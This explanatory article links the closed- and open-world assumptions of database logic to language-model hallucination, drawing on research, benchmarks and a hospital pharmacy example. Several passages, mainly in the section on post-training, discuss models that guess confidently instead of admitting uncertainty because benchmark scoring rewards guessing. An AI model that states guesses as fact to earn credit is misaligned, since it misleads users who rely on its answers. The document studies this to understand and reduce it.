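# How the openness of a task predicts an AI system's tendency to fabricate

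## Closed worlds, open worlds and fabrication

A large language model learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to write new text, including answers to questions. Some of its answers contain fabrications, which are specific claims that the model states as fact but that neither the given material nor the world supports. Examples include a court ruling that no court gave and a drug dose that appears in no guideline. Most studies use a broader term, hallucination, for false or unsupported output in general, though their definitions vary.

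Models fabricate often on some tasks and almost never on others. One explanation comes from knowledge representation, the field that studies how to store facts so that a program can reason from them. According to this explanation, models fabricate more when nobody can list everything that is true, so that failing to find something does not show it to be false. If this is right, someone deciding whether to let a model read medical records or search case law can learn much about the risk from the task alone.

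The account borrows a distinction from database research of the 1970s. Suppose someone wants to know whether there is a direct flight from A to B, and finds no entry for one in either an airline's full timetable or a traveller's notes on flights over the years. The airline has no such flight, because its timetable lists every flight it runs. The notes leave the question open for any airline, since the traveller may never have needed that route and didn't try to record every flight. This difference would remain even if the two sources had identical entries.

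Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave names to the two ways of reading a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption the collection of facts is complete, so whatever does not follow from it is false. Under the open-world assumption the collection may have gaps, and whatever does not follow from it is unknown. In symbols, write DB ⊢ P(c) when the statement P(c) has a proof from the database DB, and DB ⊬ P(c) when it has none. Closing the world adds to DB the set

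N = { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

and the program then answers every question from DB and N together.

A small table of Reiter's shows the effect of the extra set. It covers four teachers and three students, and its four rows record who teaches whom. One student has two teachers. If a user asks who does not teach that student, the program returns an empty list under the open-world assumption, because no row records that a teacher does not teach a student. Under closure, it returns the other two teachers. To get that answer without closure, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

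Closure is convenient, but it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", as Reiter wrote, and a single gap violates that condition. He thought most applications met it, which was reasonable for flight schedules and stock inventories. The large collections of general facts that people have since built from the web do not. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a short record on Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. Under closure, the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no", which is correct. But the answer is also "no" for Russian and French citizenship, both of which she held. A system that uses the open-world assumption avoids this mistake, but it can never answer "no".

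### Negation as failure

Closure specifies what a program should conclude when no proof exists, but not how the program can find out that none exists. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule for finding out, which is to infer "not P" when every possible proof of P has failed. In the following three-line program, A, B and C are airports.

```
1.  direct(A, B)
2.  direct(B, C)
3.  change(A, C)  if  direct(A, B) and direct(B, C) and not direct(A, C)
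```

The third line means that a passenger from A to C has to change planes if flights run from A to B and from B to C but not from A to C. When asked whether the passenger has to change, the program searches for a line that could establish change(A, C) and finds line 3, which has three conditions. Line 1 satisfies direct(A, B) and line 2 satisfies direct(B, C). To check "not direct(A, C)", the program starts a separate search for a proof of direct(A, C). Lines 1 and 2 concern other pairs of airports, and line 3 cannot establish a direct flight, so this search fails. That failure makes "not direct(A, C)" succeed, and the program answers that the passenger has to change.

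Nothing in the three lines rules out a direct flight from A to C. An airline that flew all three routes would also make lines 1 and 2 true. So direct(A, C) can be neither proved nor disproved from the lines, yet the program treated it as false. Clark justified this by arguing that whoever writes such a program means more than the lines express. The programmer intends the lines about direct flights as a full definition: a direct flight runs from x to y if and only if x is A and y is B, or x is B and y is C. Logicians call this stronger reading the completion of the program. If A, B and C are different airports, the completion implies that no direct flight runs from A to C. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, credit Clark with showing that whenever the rule treats a statement as false, the completion implies that it is false. They proved the converse for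 programs whose rules contain no "not".

A "no" from such a program therefore depends on both a failed search and the assumption that its lines leave out nothing relevant. Without that assumption, the failed search supports only "I have no proof of this."

The search also has to finish. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a program with the single rule "p if p". To prove p, the program must first prove p, so it loops for ever. Reiter's closure would make p false, since no proof exists. Clark's rule yields no conclusion, because the search never fails. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, explain that Clark settled for the weaker rule because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof, whereas a program can recognise a search that has ended without finding one. By the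 same standard, a search that somebody cut off after ten seconds has stopped without failing.

Suppose the airline opens a route from A to C, and someone adds a fourth line, direct(A, C). The program's side search now finds a proof, so "not direct(A, C)" fails, and the program can no longer conclude that the passenger has to change. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, a property called monotonicity. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, because a new fact can overturn an old conclusion even when all the old premises remain.

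How much this should worry a user depends on the source. Apt and Bol distinguish the timetable, where the information is complete and the program omits negative facts only to save space, from reasoning that jumps to conclusions on partial information. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety can fly, then have to withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A "no" drawn from the traveller's notes is also a conclusion from partial information. A later note may show that it is wrong, even if no airline has changed its routes.

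Closure also has a problem that adding more facts does not fix. Suppose the notes include the line "the Tuesday plane goes to B or to C, I forget which." The program cannot prove that the plane goes to B or that it goes to C, so closure adds that it goes to neither, which contradicts the original line. Reiter gave the abstract version, a database holding only "Pa or Pb", and proved that the problem cannot arise in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, which are statements that assert at most one positive thing each. Tables of flights or employees have that form, but much of what people write in prose does not. For example, a doctor's note that an infection is "viral or bacterial" would, under closure, imply that it is neither.

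### Closing part of the world

Many real sources are complete on some subject, even though few are complete on everything. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, used this observation to build a planning program for the Unix operating system. The Unix command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. Once the program has run it on the directory /tex and found only paper.tex and proofs.tex, it can conclude that /tex contains those two files and no others. It could not store the absence of every other file as separate facts, because there is no end to the file names that /tex does not contain. Instead, it stores one statement, that its list of files in /tex is complete, and keeps such statements apart from the facts themselves. The program then looks up a claim as follows.

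- If the claim is in the database, return the value stored with it, true or false.
- If the claim is absent and a statement of completeness covers it, return false.
- If the claim is absent and no such statement covers it, return unknown.

This is a local closed world, a part of an otherwise incomplete body of knowledge that somebody or something has declared complete. Golden and colleagues insist that their program makes no closed-world assumption here. The program has carried out an action that returns a complete result, so there are grounds for its "no".

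The program also uses those grounds to decide when to stop looking. In another of their examples, a software agent wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It asks the airline and finds none. If it knows that the answer covers all of the airline's flights, it can stop. Otherwise it has to go on to the travel agents, and it may well contact the same agency several times under different directory entries.

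Local closure can lapse. If the program knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length and must drop the statement that its lengths are complete. Moving a new file into the directory has the same effect, but moving one out does not. The basic design assumes that no outside event changes the files without the program's knowledge. The working system relaxed this assumption by attaching expiry times to the program's beliefs.

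Database researchers have asked a related question about when a database with gaps can still return a complete answer to a whole query. Levy (1996) studied this in *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, and Levy's later patent, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (1999), contains a test: an answer is complete if inserting further rows could not change it. If a table has all of an airline's flights within Canada but only some of its flights abroad, a list of flights from Toronto to Vancouver drawn from it is complete, because any missing row concerns a flight abroad. A list of all flights out of Toronto fails the test, because the missing rows could include flights from Toronto to other countries.

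All of these methods depend on a completeness statement, a declaration that a source holds every true fact of a named kind, for a named scope and date. Razniewski and colleagues define the core of it by comparing the available collection K with an ideal collection Kⁱ that contains every true fact in the domain. For a selection σ, such as "everyone whom Marie Curie advised", the statement holds when

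σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

that is, when the available collection and the ideal one give the same list. Their sample record has eight people under that heading. Declare the list complete, and it follows that Curie did not advise Louis de Broglie, although no entry mentions him. An independent count can expose a false declaration. If Curie received 37 awards, the figure the survey uses, and the record has two, then the record holds about 5.4 per cent of them, and its silence about any particular award means next to nothing.

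When nobody has declared whether a record is complete, programs sometimes guess. A common guess is that a record with at least one value under a heading has all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this works well for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one. Even a method that combined several such clues did poorly for spouses. The guess is wrong for Curie's citizenship, because the record lists one country and she had three.

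For some kinds of fact, the ideal collection does not exist. Albert Einstein's violin playing was plainly a hobby, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate was one too. Without an agreed answer, there is no full list of his hobbies to check a source against, so nobody can truthfully declare a list complete. They suggest narrowing the category, for instance to hobbies pursued in a registered association. Such a list could be completed, but it would answer a narrower question than people usually ask.

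### What counts as a fabrication

The errors so far have been false denials, but the same distinction applies to invented claims. Suppose a language model invents a direct flight from A to B at 9.40. Anyone with the full timetable can show that the claim is false because the flight isn't listed. Someone with only the traveller's notes can't, because the notes may leave out real flights.

Whether a claim counts as an error thus depends on what the checker compares it with, and researchers have compared model output with quite different things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it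 contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might not, because it is true.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination makes the same few choices, usually without announcing them. One is the reference world, the body of facts against which the evaluator judges claims. Another is the view, the part of that world which the model can see when it answers. A conflict policy settles which source wins when two disagree. Given these, a truth function assigns each separate claim in the output one of three values: true, false or unknown. In their notation, an output y written in response to an input x hallucinates, relative to a reference world W and a conflict policy P, exactly when

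T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

where T is the truth function that W and P determine. The three values are the ones that Golden and colleagues' program returned for its files.

The formula does not depend on why the claim is false. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong, which excludes a model that represents its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, because an outsider can check a claim far more easily than the model's picture of the world.

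An example from Liu and colleagues shows how the reference world affects which claims in a summary count as false. An article reports that a company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion where analysts had expected $2.3 billion, but the model's summary says TechCorp exceeded expectations. The article contradicts this claim, so it is false whether or not the article is complete. Liu and colleagues also stipulate that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events", which settles claims about things the article never mentions. If the summary had added that TechCorp announced layoffs the next day, that claim would count as false under their definition because the article doesn't mention layoffs.

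| Reference world | The layoffs happened | The model made them up |
|---|---|---|
| The article, declared complete | False, a hallucination | False, a hallucination |
| The article, not declared complete | Unknown, no hallucination | Unknown, no hallucination |
| Events as they took place | True, no hallucination | False, a hallucination |

In every row, only the invented layoffs are a fabrication, but an evaluator relying on the article cannot distinguish them from real ones. The evaluator counts true and invented additions alike as hallucinations if the declaration is present, and counts neither if it is absent. Liu and colleagues give an example of an invention that is not counted. A model is given a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, yet says it has a population of two million. Their truth function returns "unknown" for the figure, so the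 figure by itself is not a hallucination in their sense. It is still a fabrication, because neither the document nor the world supports it. Conversely, an evaluator may score the reply about Sherlock Holmes as a hallucination against the passage, but it is not a fabrication, because the world supports it.

Their example of a question without documents is more open than the summary in one respect: the model has no text in front of it and answers from memory, so its view of the reference world is empty. Asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, the model names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. The reference world is still closed, because Liu and colleagues specify that the official Nobel records uniquely determine the winners for each year. An evaluator can therefore mark "Murakami won" as false and not merely as unsupported. If the reference world were instead a patchy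 archive of news stories that lacked the 2023 announcement, the same sentence would be "unknown". For a question about Einstein's hobbies, the evaluator would have no complete record to consult.

Liu and colleagues concede that questions about the world at large have no single complete reference world. They advise evaluators to build one from a bounded source with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. A companion benchmark, HalluWorld, goes further by using artificial worlds in which the designers have specified every fact. Fixing the source makes results repeatable, but it changes what they measure. A perfect score against last year's guidelines shows only that a model agrees with those guidelines, which may not be what a doctor needs to know.

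*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) uses "closed world" in a different sense from Reiter's. It calls a setting closed when the data a model trained on match the cases it is later used on, and argues that hallucination is unavoidable in any other setting. A footnote distinguishes this usage from the logical one, but the title does not, which can mislead readers. A task can be closed in one sense and open in the other. A complete timetable for a newly founded airline is a closed world in Reiter's sense, even if it resembles little in the model's training data. Questions about the hobbies of famous scientists may closely resemble the training data, but they have no complete list of answers.

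## Grading how open a task is

One response can contain both closed and open parts, so a label such as "medical" or "legal" is a poor guide to the risk of fabrication. A grader can judge that risk better by answering five questions about what the model will assert.

1. Can anyone list the true facts?
2. Does the model see all of them?
3. Is the set of possible answers bounded?
4. May the model answer "none" or "cannot be determined"?
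5. How many separate claims does one response make?

These questions combine ideas from several sources. They are not an established scale, and there is no agreed way to weigh one answer against another. The first two concern the reference world and the model's view of it, as Liu and colleagues use those terms. The others draw on health-record standards, studies of question formats, and benchmarks that split a response into claims.

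### What the answers look like

**Can anyone list the true facts?** Some questions have a complete list of true answers, such as who has won a Nobel Prize, while others, such as what hobbies Einstein had, do not. An evaluator who mistakes a partial list for a full one will count true claims as fabrications. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on nine tasks. In the programming task, it searched the Python Package Index, a public catalogue of Python software, for every package that a model's code imported, and counted any missing package as hallucinated. One package counted as hallucinated by GPT-4 was win32com, which is real but is installed under the name pywin32. The researchers found that some of the missing packages had another name in the index and that others were local to a single project. The index lists published packages, so it is only a partial list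 of what a program can import. The opposite mistake is to treat a full list as partial, so that the system never answers "no" even when the list would justify it.

**Does the model have access to all of them?** The answer is yes if the prompt contains the whole list or the system can query all of it, and no if the model is given only an excerpt or answers from memory. When several records cover the same facts, the grade depends on which of them the model is given. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, a 2026 audit, found an allergy status in the drug chart for 94.3 per cent of patients but in the clinical notes for only 25.0 per cent. If a developer assumed the notes were the whole record, the assistant would treat a missing entry as "no allergy". If the developer assumed a complete record was partial, the assistant would keep searching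 or hedging when it already had the answer.

**Is the set of possible answers bounded?** The set is bounded if the model must choose yes or no, pick from a fixed set of codes or copy a phrase from a passage. A program can then reject anything outside the set. Names, titles and free text have no such limit, and a developer who overlooks this will let invented values through. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) put 369,837 questions to GPT-4o and counted incorrect answers as hallucinations. The risk of hallucination stayed low at every question length when the model took its answer from a given passage, but rose sharply with question length when it composed the answer itself. The formats drew largely on different sets of questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

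**May the model answer "none" or "cannot be determined"?** Only "none" requires a complete list that the model can see. A form that offers "none" but not "cannot be determined" leads the model to answer "none" when information is missing, and a required field that offers neither encourages it to fabricate an answer.

The wording of a request can have the same effect. One HALOGEN prompt asks for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", though none does, and tells the model to reply "no response" if it cannot answer. On prompts like this, which ask for more items than exist but allow the model to abstain, GPT-4 still gave an answer 39 per cent of the time.

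Newer models have the same trouble in realistic settings. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about long records of commands typed at a computer terminal. When the right answer was "cannot be determined", the two best models got 23.1 per cent of the questions wrong. In much simpler grid worlds, they made errors on at most 0.3 per cent of the questions about uncertainty.

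**How many separate claims does one response make?** A plain "yes" makes one, and a biography can make dozens. If each claim has probability p of being a fabrication, and the errors are independent, then a response with n claims contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a response contains at least one error is 1 per cent for a single claim but about 26 per cent for thirty. The second figure would be lower if errors cluster in a few responses, but a team that tests a model on one-claim questions and then lets it write reports will still badly underestimate how many reports contain an error. Anyone counting claims should also keep the hedges, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

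### Why the unit is the claim

The first four questions apply to each claim separately, because a single task can produce claims with different grades. Suppose a model summarises a hospital discharge letter. When the summary restates the letter, all the relevant facts are in the letter, and the model can see them. If the same summary adds that the prescribed drug is the usual first choice for the patient's condition, that claim is open, because the letter doesn't contain the facts needed to check it.

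An evaluator who grades the whole summary as closed will miss such additions or misjudge them. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 errors in summaries by their better models. They counted anything the source did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. The models had added an outside fact in 17 cases, 11 of them from one small model, and had misread the source in the other 83, so most of the errors were in the closed part of the task. A closed grade therefore does not guarantee accuracy. This does not show that closed claims are riskier, because a summary normally contains far more restatement than background, and the researchers did not report an error rate for each kind of claim.

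### A hospital pharmacy assistant

Imagine that a hospital gives its pharmacists an assistant built on a language model. A pharmacist asks it three questions:

- (a) Is this drug on the hospital's list of stocked drugs?
- (b) Is this patient allergic to penicillin?
- (c) Has any published study reported an interaction between these two drugs?

In each case the assistant searches and finds nothing. Only in the first does an empty search justify a "no" without further information.

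Pharmacists call the list in question (a) a formulary. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a continually updated list of available medications and describes the committee that manages it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a hospital to maintain one. A drug is a formulary drug only if the hospital has listed it, so the list cannot accidentally omit one. The assistant must search the whole current list, under every name the drug goes by. If it does, question (a) is closed, because the facts are listed and in view, the answer is yes or no, "no" is an ordinary reply, and the response makes one claim.

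The closure covers only the list. Ciccarello and colleagues also advise hospitals to have policies for shortages and for drugs outside the formulary. A listed drug may therefore be out of stock, and the hospital may be able to obtain an unlisted one. If the assistant infers "we cannot get it" from "it is not on the formulary", it makes a second claim that the list does not support.

Question (b) is about how the patient's body reacts to penicillin, but the record contains only what somebody has written down. An allergy list can be empty for several reasons, and HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, gives each a code in *List Empty Reasons* (2024). "Nil known" means that a clinician has made reasonable enquiries and found nothing to list. It is "not a default position asserted by a computer system". "Not asked" means that nobody has enquired, and "unavailable" covers cases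 such as an unconscious patient. HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data*, part of a standard for patient summaries, requires a summary with no allergy entries to include a reason. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians to record "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain".

A dated entry of "none known" works as a completeness statement because somebody has declared that the list holds every allergy known at that time. Question (b) is then closed, and the assistant can answer that the patient has no known penicillin allergy. It still cannot promise that the patient will tolerate the drug, because the patient may have forgotten a childhood reaction or never have taken penicillin. NICE tells staff to confirm the status with the patient before prescribing any drug. Without the declaration, the first two grading questions get open answers, and the assistant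 can report only that the record does not establish whether the patient has a known penicillin allergy.

How often a blank allergy list is wrong depends on which record it comes from. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) covers 223 patients at a Madrid hospital, all with a drug allergy on record somewhere. The allergy was only in the hospital's system for 94 patients, only in the primary care system for 36, in both for 88, and only in free-text notes for the other five. An assistant that read just the hospital's allergy list would have found no allergy for 41 of these patients, and one that read just the primary care list would have found none for 99. One patient whose allergy was missing from the electronic record went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The study could not count people whose allergies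 appear in neither system, so it does not show how often a blank list is wrong overall.

Question (c) is open no matter how well the hospital keeps its records. No catalogue contains every published study, new studies appear all the time, and the assistant sees only what its search returns or what it retains from training. It can answer "yes" if it finds one genuine study. However many searches fail, it can't answer "no", and can report only that a particular search on a particular date found none.

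The question is also more open than it looks. A useful "yes" has to name the study, and there is no fixed set of titles to choose from. Each citation involves several claims, including that the paper exists, that the named people wrote it and that it reports the interaction. HALOGEN tests only whether a reference exists, by looking up its title in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. Ravichander and colleagues note that a model may still attribute a false claim to a real paper.

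### Four common tasks

The same questions give quite different profiles for four tasks that people often hand to language models.

| | Document summary | Field extraction | Literature search | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts listed? | Yes, for claims about the document | Yes, in the document | No | For some claims, such as offices held |
| All in view? | Yes, if the model gets the whole document | Yes, if the model gets the whole document | No | No, if the model writes from memory |
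| Answers bounded? | No | Yes, to values in the document or fixed codes | No | No |
| "None" permitted? | Yes, the model can leave a topic out | Only if the form offers "not stated" | Only as "this search found none" | Rarely, since the request assumes a life story to tell |
| Claims per response | Several or many | One per field | Several per reference | Often dozens |

Field extraction, such as copying the invoice number and due date from an invoice, is the most closed of the four tasks. That grade depends on whether the form accepts blanks, because if it doesn't, the model has to enter something even when an invoice has no due date. Biography varies most in openness from claim to claim. A date of birth has one correct value and usually an official record, whereas nobody can list everything that influenced a novelist. If the user supplies a full CV and asks for a biography based only on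 that, the task is about as open as a summary.

### Openness is not difficulty

A closed task can still be hard. In chess, the board shows every piece and the rules determine every legal move, so HalluWorld's chess questions leave out "cannot be determined" as an answer. GPT-5.5 still got 47.3 per cent of the questions about captures and undefended pieces wrong when it had to answer without reasoning first, but got them all right when it could reason first. HalluWorld counts these errors as hallucinations, but they look more like failures to work out the position than the result of missing facts.

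Small talk is open and easy. Nobody could list every acceptable reply to a remark about the weather, but almost any reply will do, and most make no specific claim that could be false.

The distinction matters because more reasoning can solve a hard chess position but cannot supply a missing allergy record. On HalluWorld's terminal questions, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 86.4 per cent to about 95 per cent. On the questions about uncertainty, however, the model scored lower at three of the four reasoning settings than it did without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, improved on every kind of terminal question as it reasoned more.

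Noticing that something is missing can itself be difficult. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The models had both versions, so the task was closed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 69.6 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. When the researchers instead inserted extra lines into poems, the three models tested found almost all of the added lines. Newer models may well do better at spotting omissions. For question (a), though, the hospital doesn't need to rely on the model to notice a gap, because an ordinary database query can show that a drug is not on the formulary.

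## Why language models invent more when the world is open

A model given an open task could admit that it doesn't know, so the task's openness alone does not explain why it would invent facts. The most developed explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They revised the paper for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which includes fabrications and slips such as miscounting letters, but never the answer "I don't know".

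In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and so to assign a probability to any text it might write. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward the model for continuing to produce them.

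### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains no false statements. Their proof links writing a text to the easier task of judging whether a text is valid.

Any pretrained model can serve as a judge, because one can count a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the source of the training data and half are errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

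err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The model accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all the plausible ones.
- δ is the gap between two shares: how much of the training source's text lies above that threshold, and how much of the model's own output does.

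The factor of two comes from the two ways to misjudge an item. If the model accepts an error, this adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because each error makes up that share of the test. But the model accepts only texts that it writes with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the model rejects some valid texts. If δ is small, the model's output falls below the threshold about as often as the training source's text does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for only a little of that output, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must be errors.

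For example, a model might be asked for a person's birthday that was not in its training data. If we ignore leap years and the option of answering "I don't know", one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that has learned only that people are born all year round gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent, and a random guess is indeed wrong 364 times in 365. If the model had memorised the date, err_iiv would be zero and the bound would allow perfect accuracy.

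The result is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards better predictions, and a model that put too much or too little total probability above the threshold could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities.

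### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory predicts that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the singleton rate, sr, which is the fraction of facts of that kind that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later papers extended it to questions and "I don't know" answers.

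The errors fall on facts that never appear in the training data, and the singleton rate estimates how common those are. A model can memorise the facts that appear once, so it need not make errors on them. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth.

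The full theorem has some correction terms. With N training examples, and at least m wrong answers available for every question, a model's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For birthdays m is 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound is about 18 per cent, less δ. With one million it falls to about 8 per cent, and with ten thousand it says nothing. The "at least 20 per cent" in the example is therefore a statement about very large training sets.

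The supplement to the *Nature* article contains the proof. If the model never saw someone's birthday, its training would have gone the same way whatever the true date was, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn after training ended. Whichever dates the model accepts, its judgements about that person will on average be no better than coin flips, and twice an error rate of one half is one. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the text and guesses at random for people who are missing. Its error rate is barely above the bound.

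Adding many honest statements of ignorance to the training text may not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer itself.

Country capitals, by contrast, appear again and again in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem does not predict this success, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error rate. For example, authors and publishers publicise their work, so one would expect most book and article titles to appear several times, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

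In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran experiments to test the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, the results largely support it.

Anyone applying the figure to a real task should also check which questions users will ask. The theorem assumes that questions come in the same proportions as the facts in the training text. A model that does well on the public's questions about celebrities may do far worse on a genealogist's questions.

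### What the theory implies about openness

Kalai and colleagues' result bears on most of the five grading questions, though they do not write about open and closed worlds. It most strongly supports the second question, whether the model can see all the relevant facts. Birthdays count as closed on the other four: registries list them, there are only 365 or 366 possible answers, the model may say that it doesn't know, and each answer makes one claim. Yet when a pretrained model gives a date for a birthday it never saw in training, the date is nearly always wrong. If the prompt contains the registry entry, the model can copy the date regardless of how often it appeared in training. Without such a source, an open task depends on facts that the model may have seen once or never.

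The number of possible answers also matters. For a yes-or-no question |E| is one, so the first bound is useless, but Kalai and colleagues prove another for multiple choice. With C options, a model that can't tell valid answers from invalid ones better than a coin flip must be wrong at least 1 − 1/C of the time. That minimum is one half for two options and 364/365 for birthdays. A fixed list of options therefore lowers the error rate of a blind guess, even though the guess is no better informed.

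The theory helps little with the first grading question, whether anyone can list the true facts. It assumes that every text is either valid or an error, and therefore that a complete reference world already exists. Someone would have to decide what counts as a hobby before applying the theory to Einstein's hobbies.

Models also make errors when no facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained everything needed for the answer, but the model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Reasoning also removed the errors on HalluWorld's chess questions.

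### Why later training leaves guessing in place

The bounds apply to calibrated pretrained models, but few people deploy such models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated and so break the link between its singleton rate and its error rate. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues regard some loss of calibration as necessary, since their theorem implies that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ. A singleton rate of 20 per cent is therefore not a forecast of a finished assistant's error rate.

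Language models still guess after they have been trained as assistants, and Kalai and colleagues blame how developers score them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

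| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score much higher. In a further experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated such penalties in the prompt.

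They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 points for a fair answer that contains hallucinations but only 3 or 4 for an unhelpful one, and a grader might well consider "I don't know" unhelpful.

The argument about scoring is sound, but it does not establish how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models against different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate also suggests that developers can resist the incentive to guess.

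For the hospital's question about published drug interactions, the incentive to guess matters most when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool does not change the scoring, so a guess still scores higher than an abstention when the search yields no confident answer. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" may therefore be less effective than it looks, because the model may have learned that such answers get no credit.

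### Learning without examples of falsehood

Pretraining text also contains many statements that people believed, but few labels marking statements as false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. They count any output outside the set of true statements as a hallucination.

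The formal setup has many possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector is not given which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and each arrives eventually. It can also check whether a language model would produce a given statement. After each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether the language model ever produces anything false, and it succeeds if its verdict is correct from some point on.

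For example, suppose an airline numbers its flights from 1 upwards, and the detector knows only that the airline either stops at some number or has a flight for every number. A language model claims that every flight number exists. After the detector has seen flights 1 to 40, the airline may stop there or continue. Another real flight would show that the airline has not stopped yet, but no real flight can show that it has. True statements eventually contradict any candidate world that is too small, but never one that is too large.

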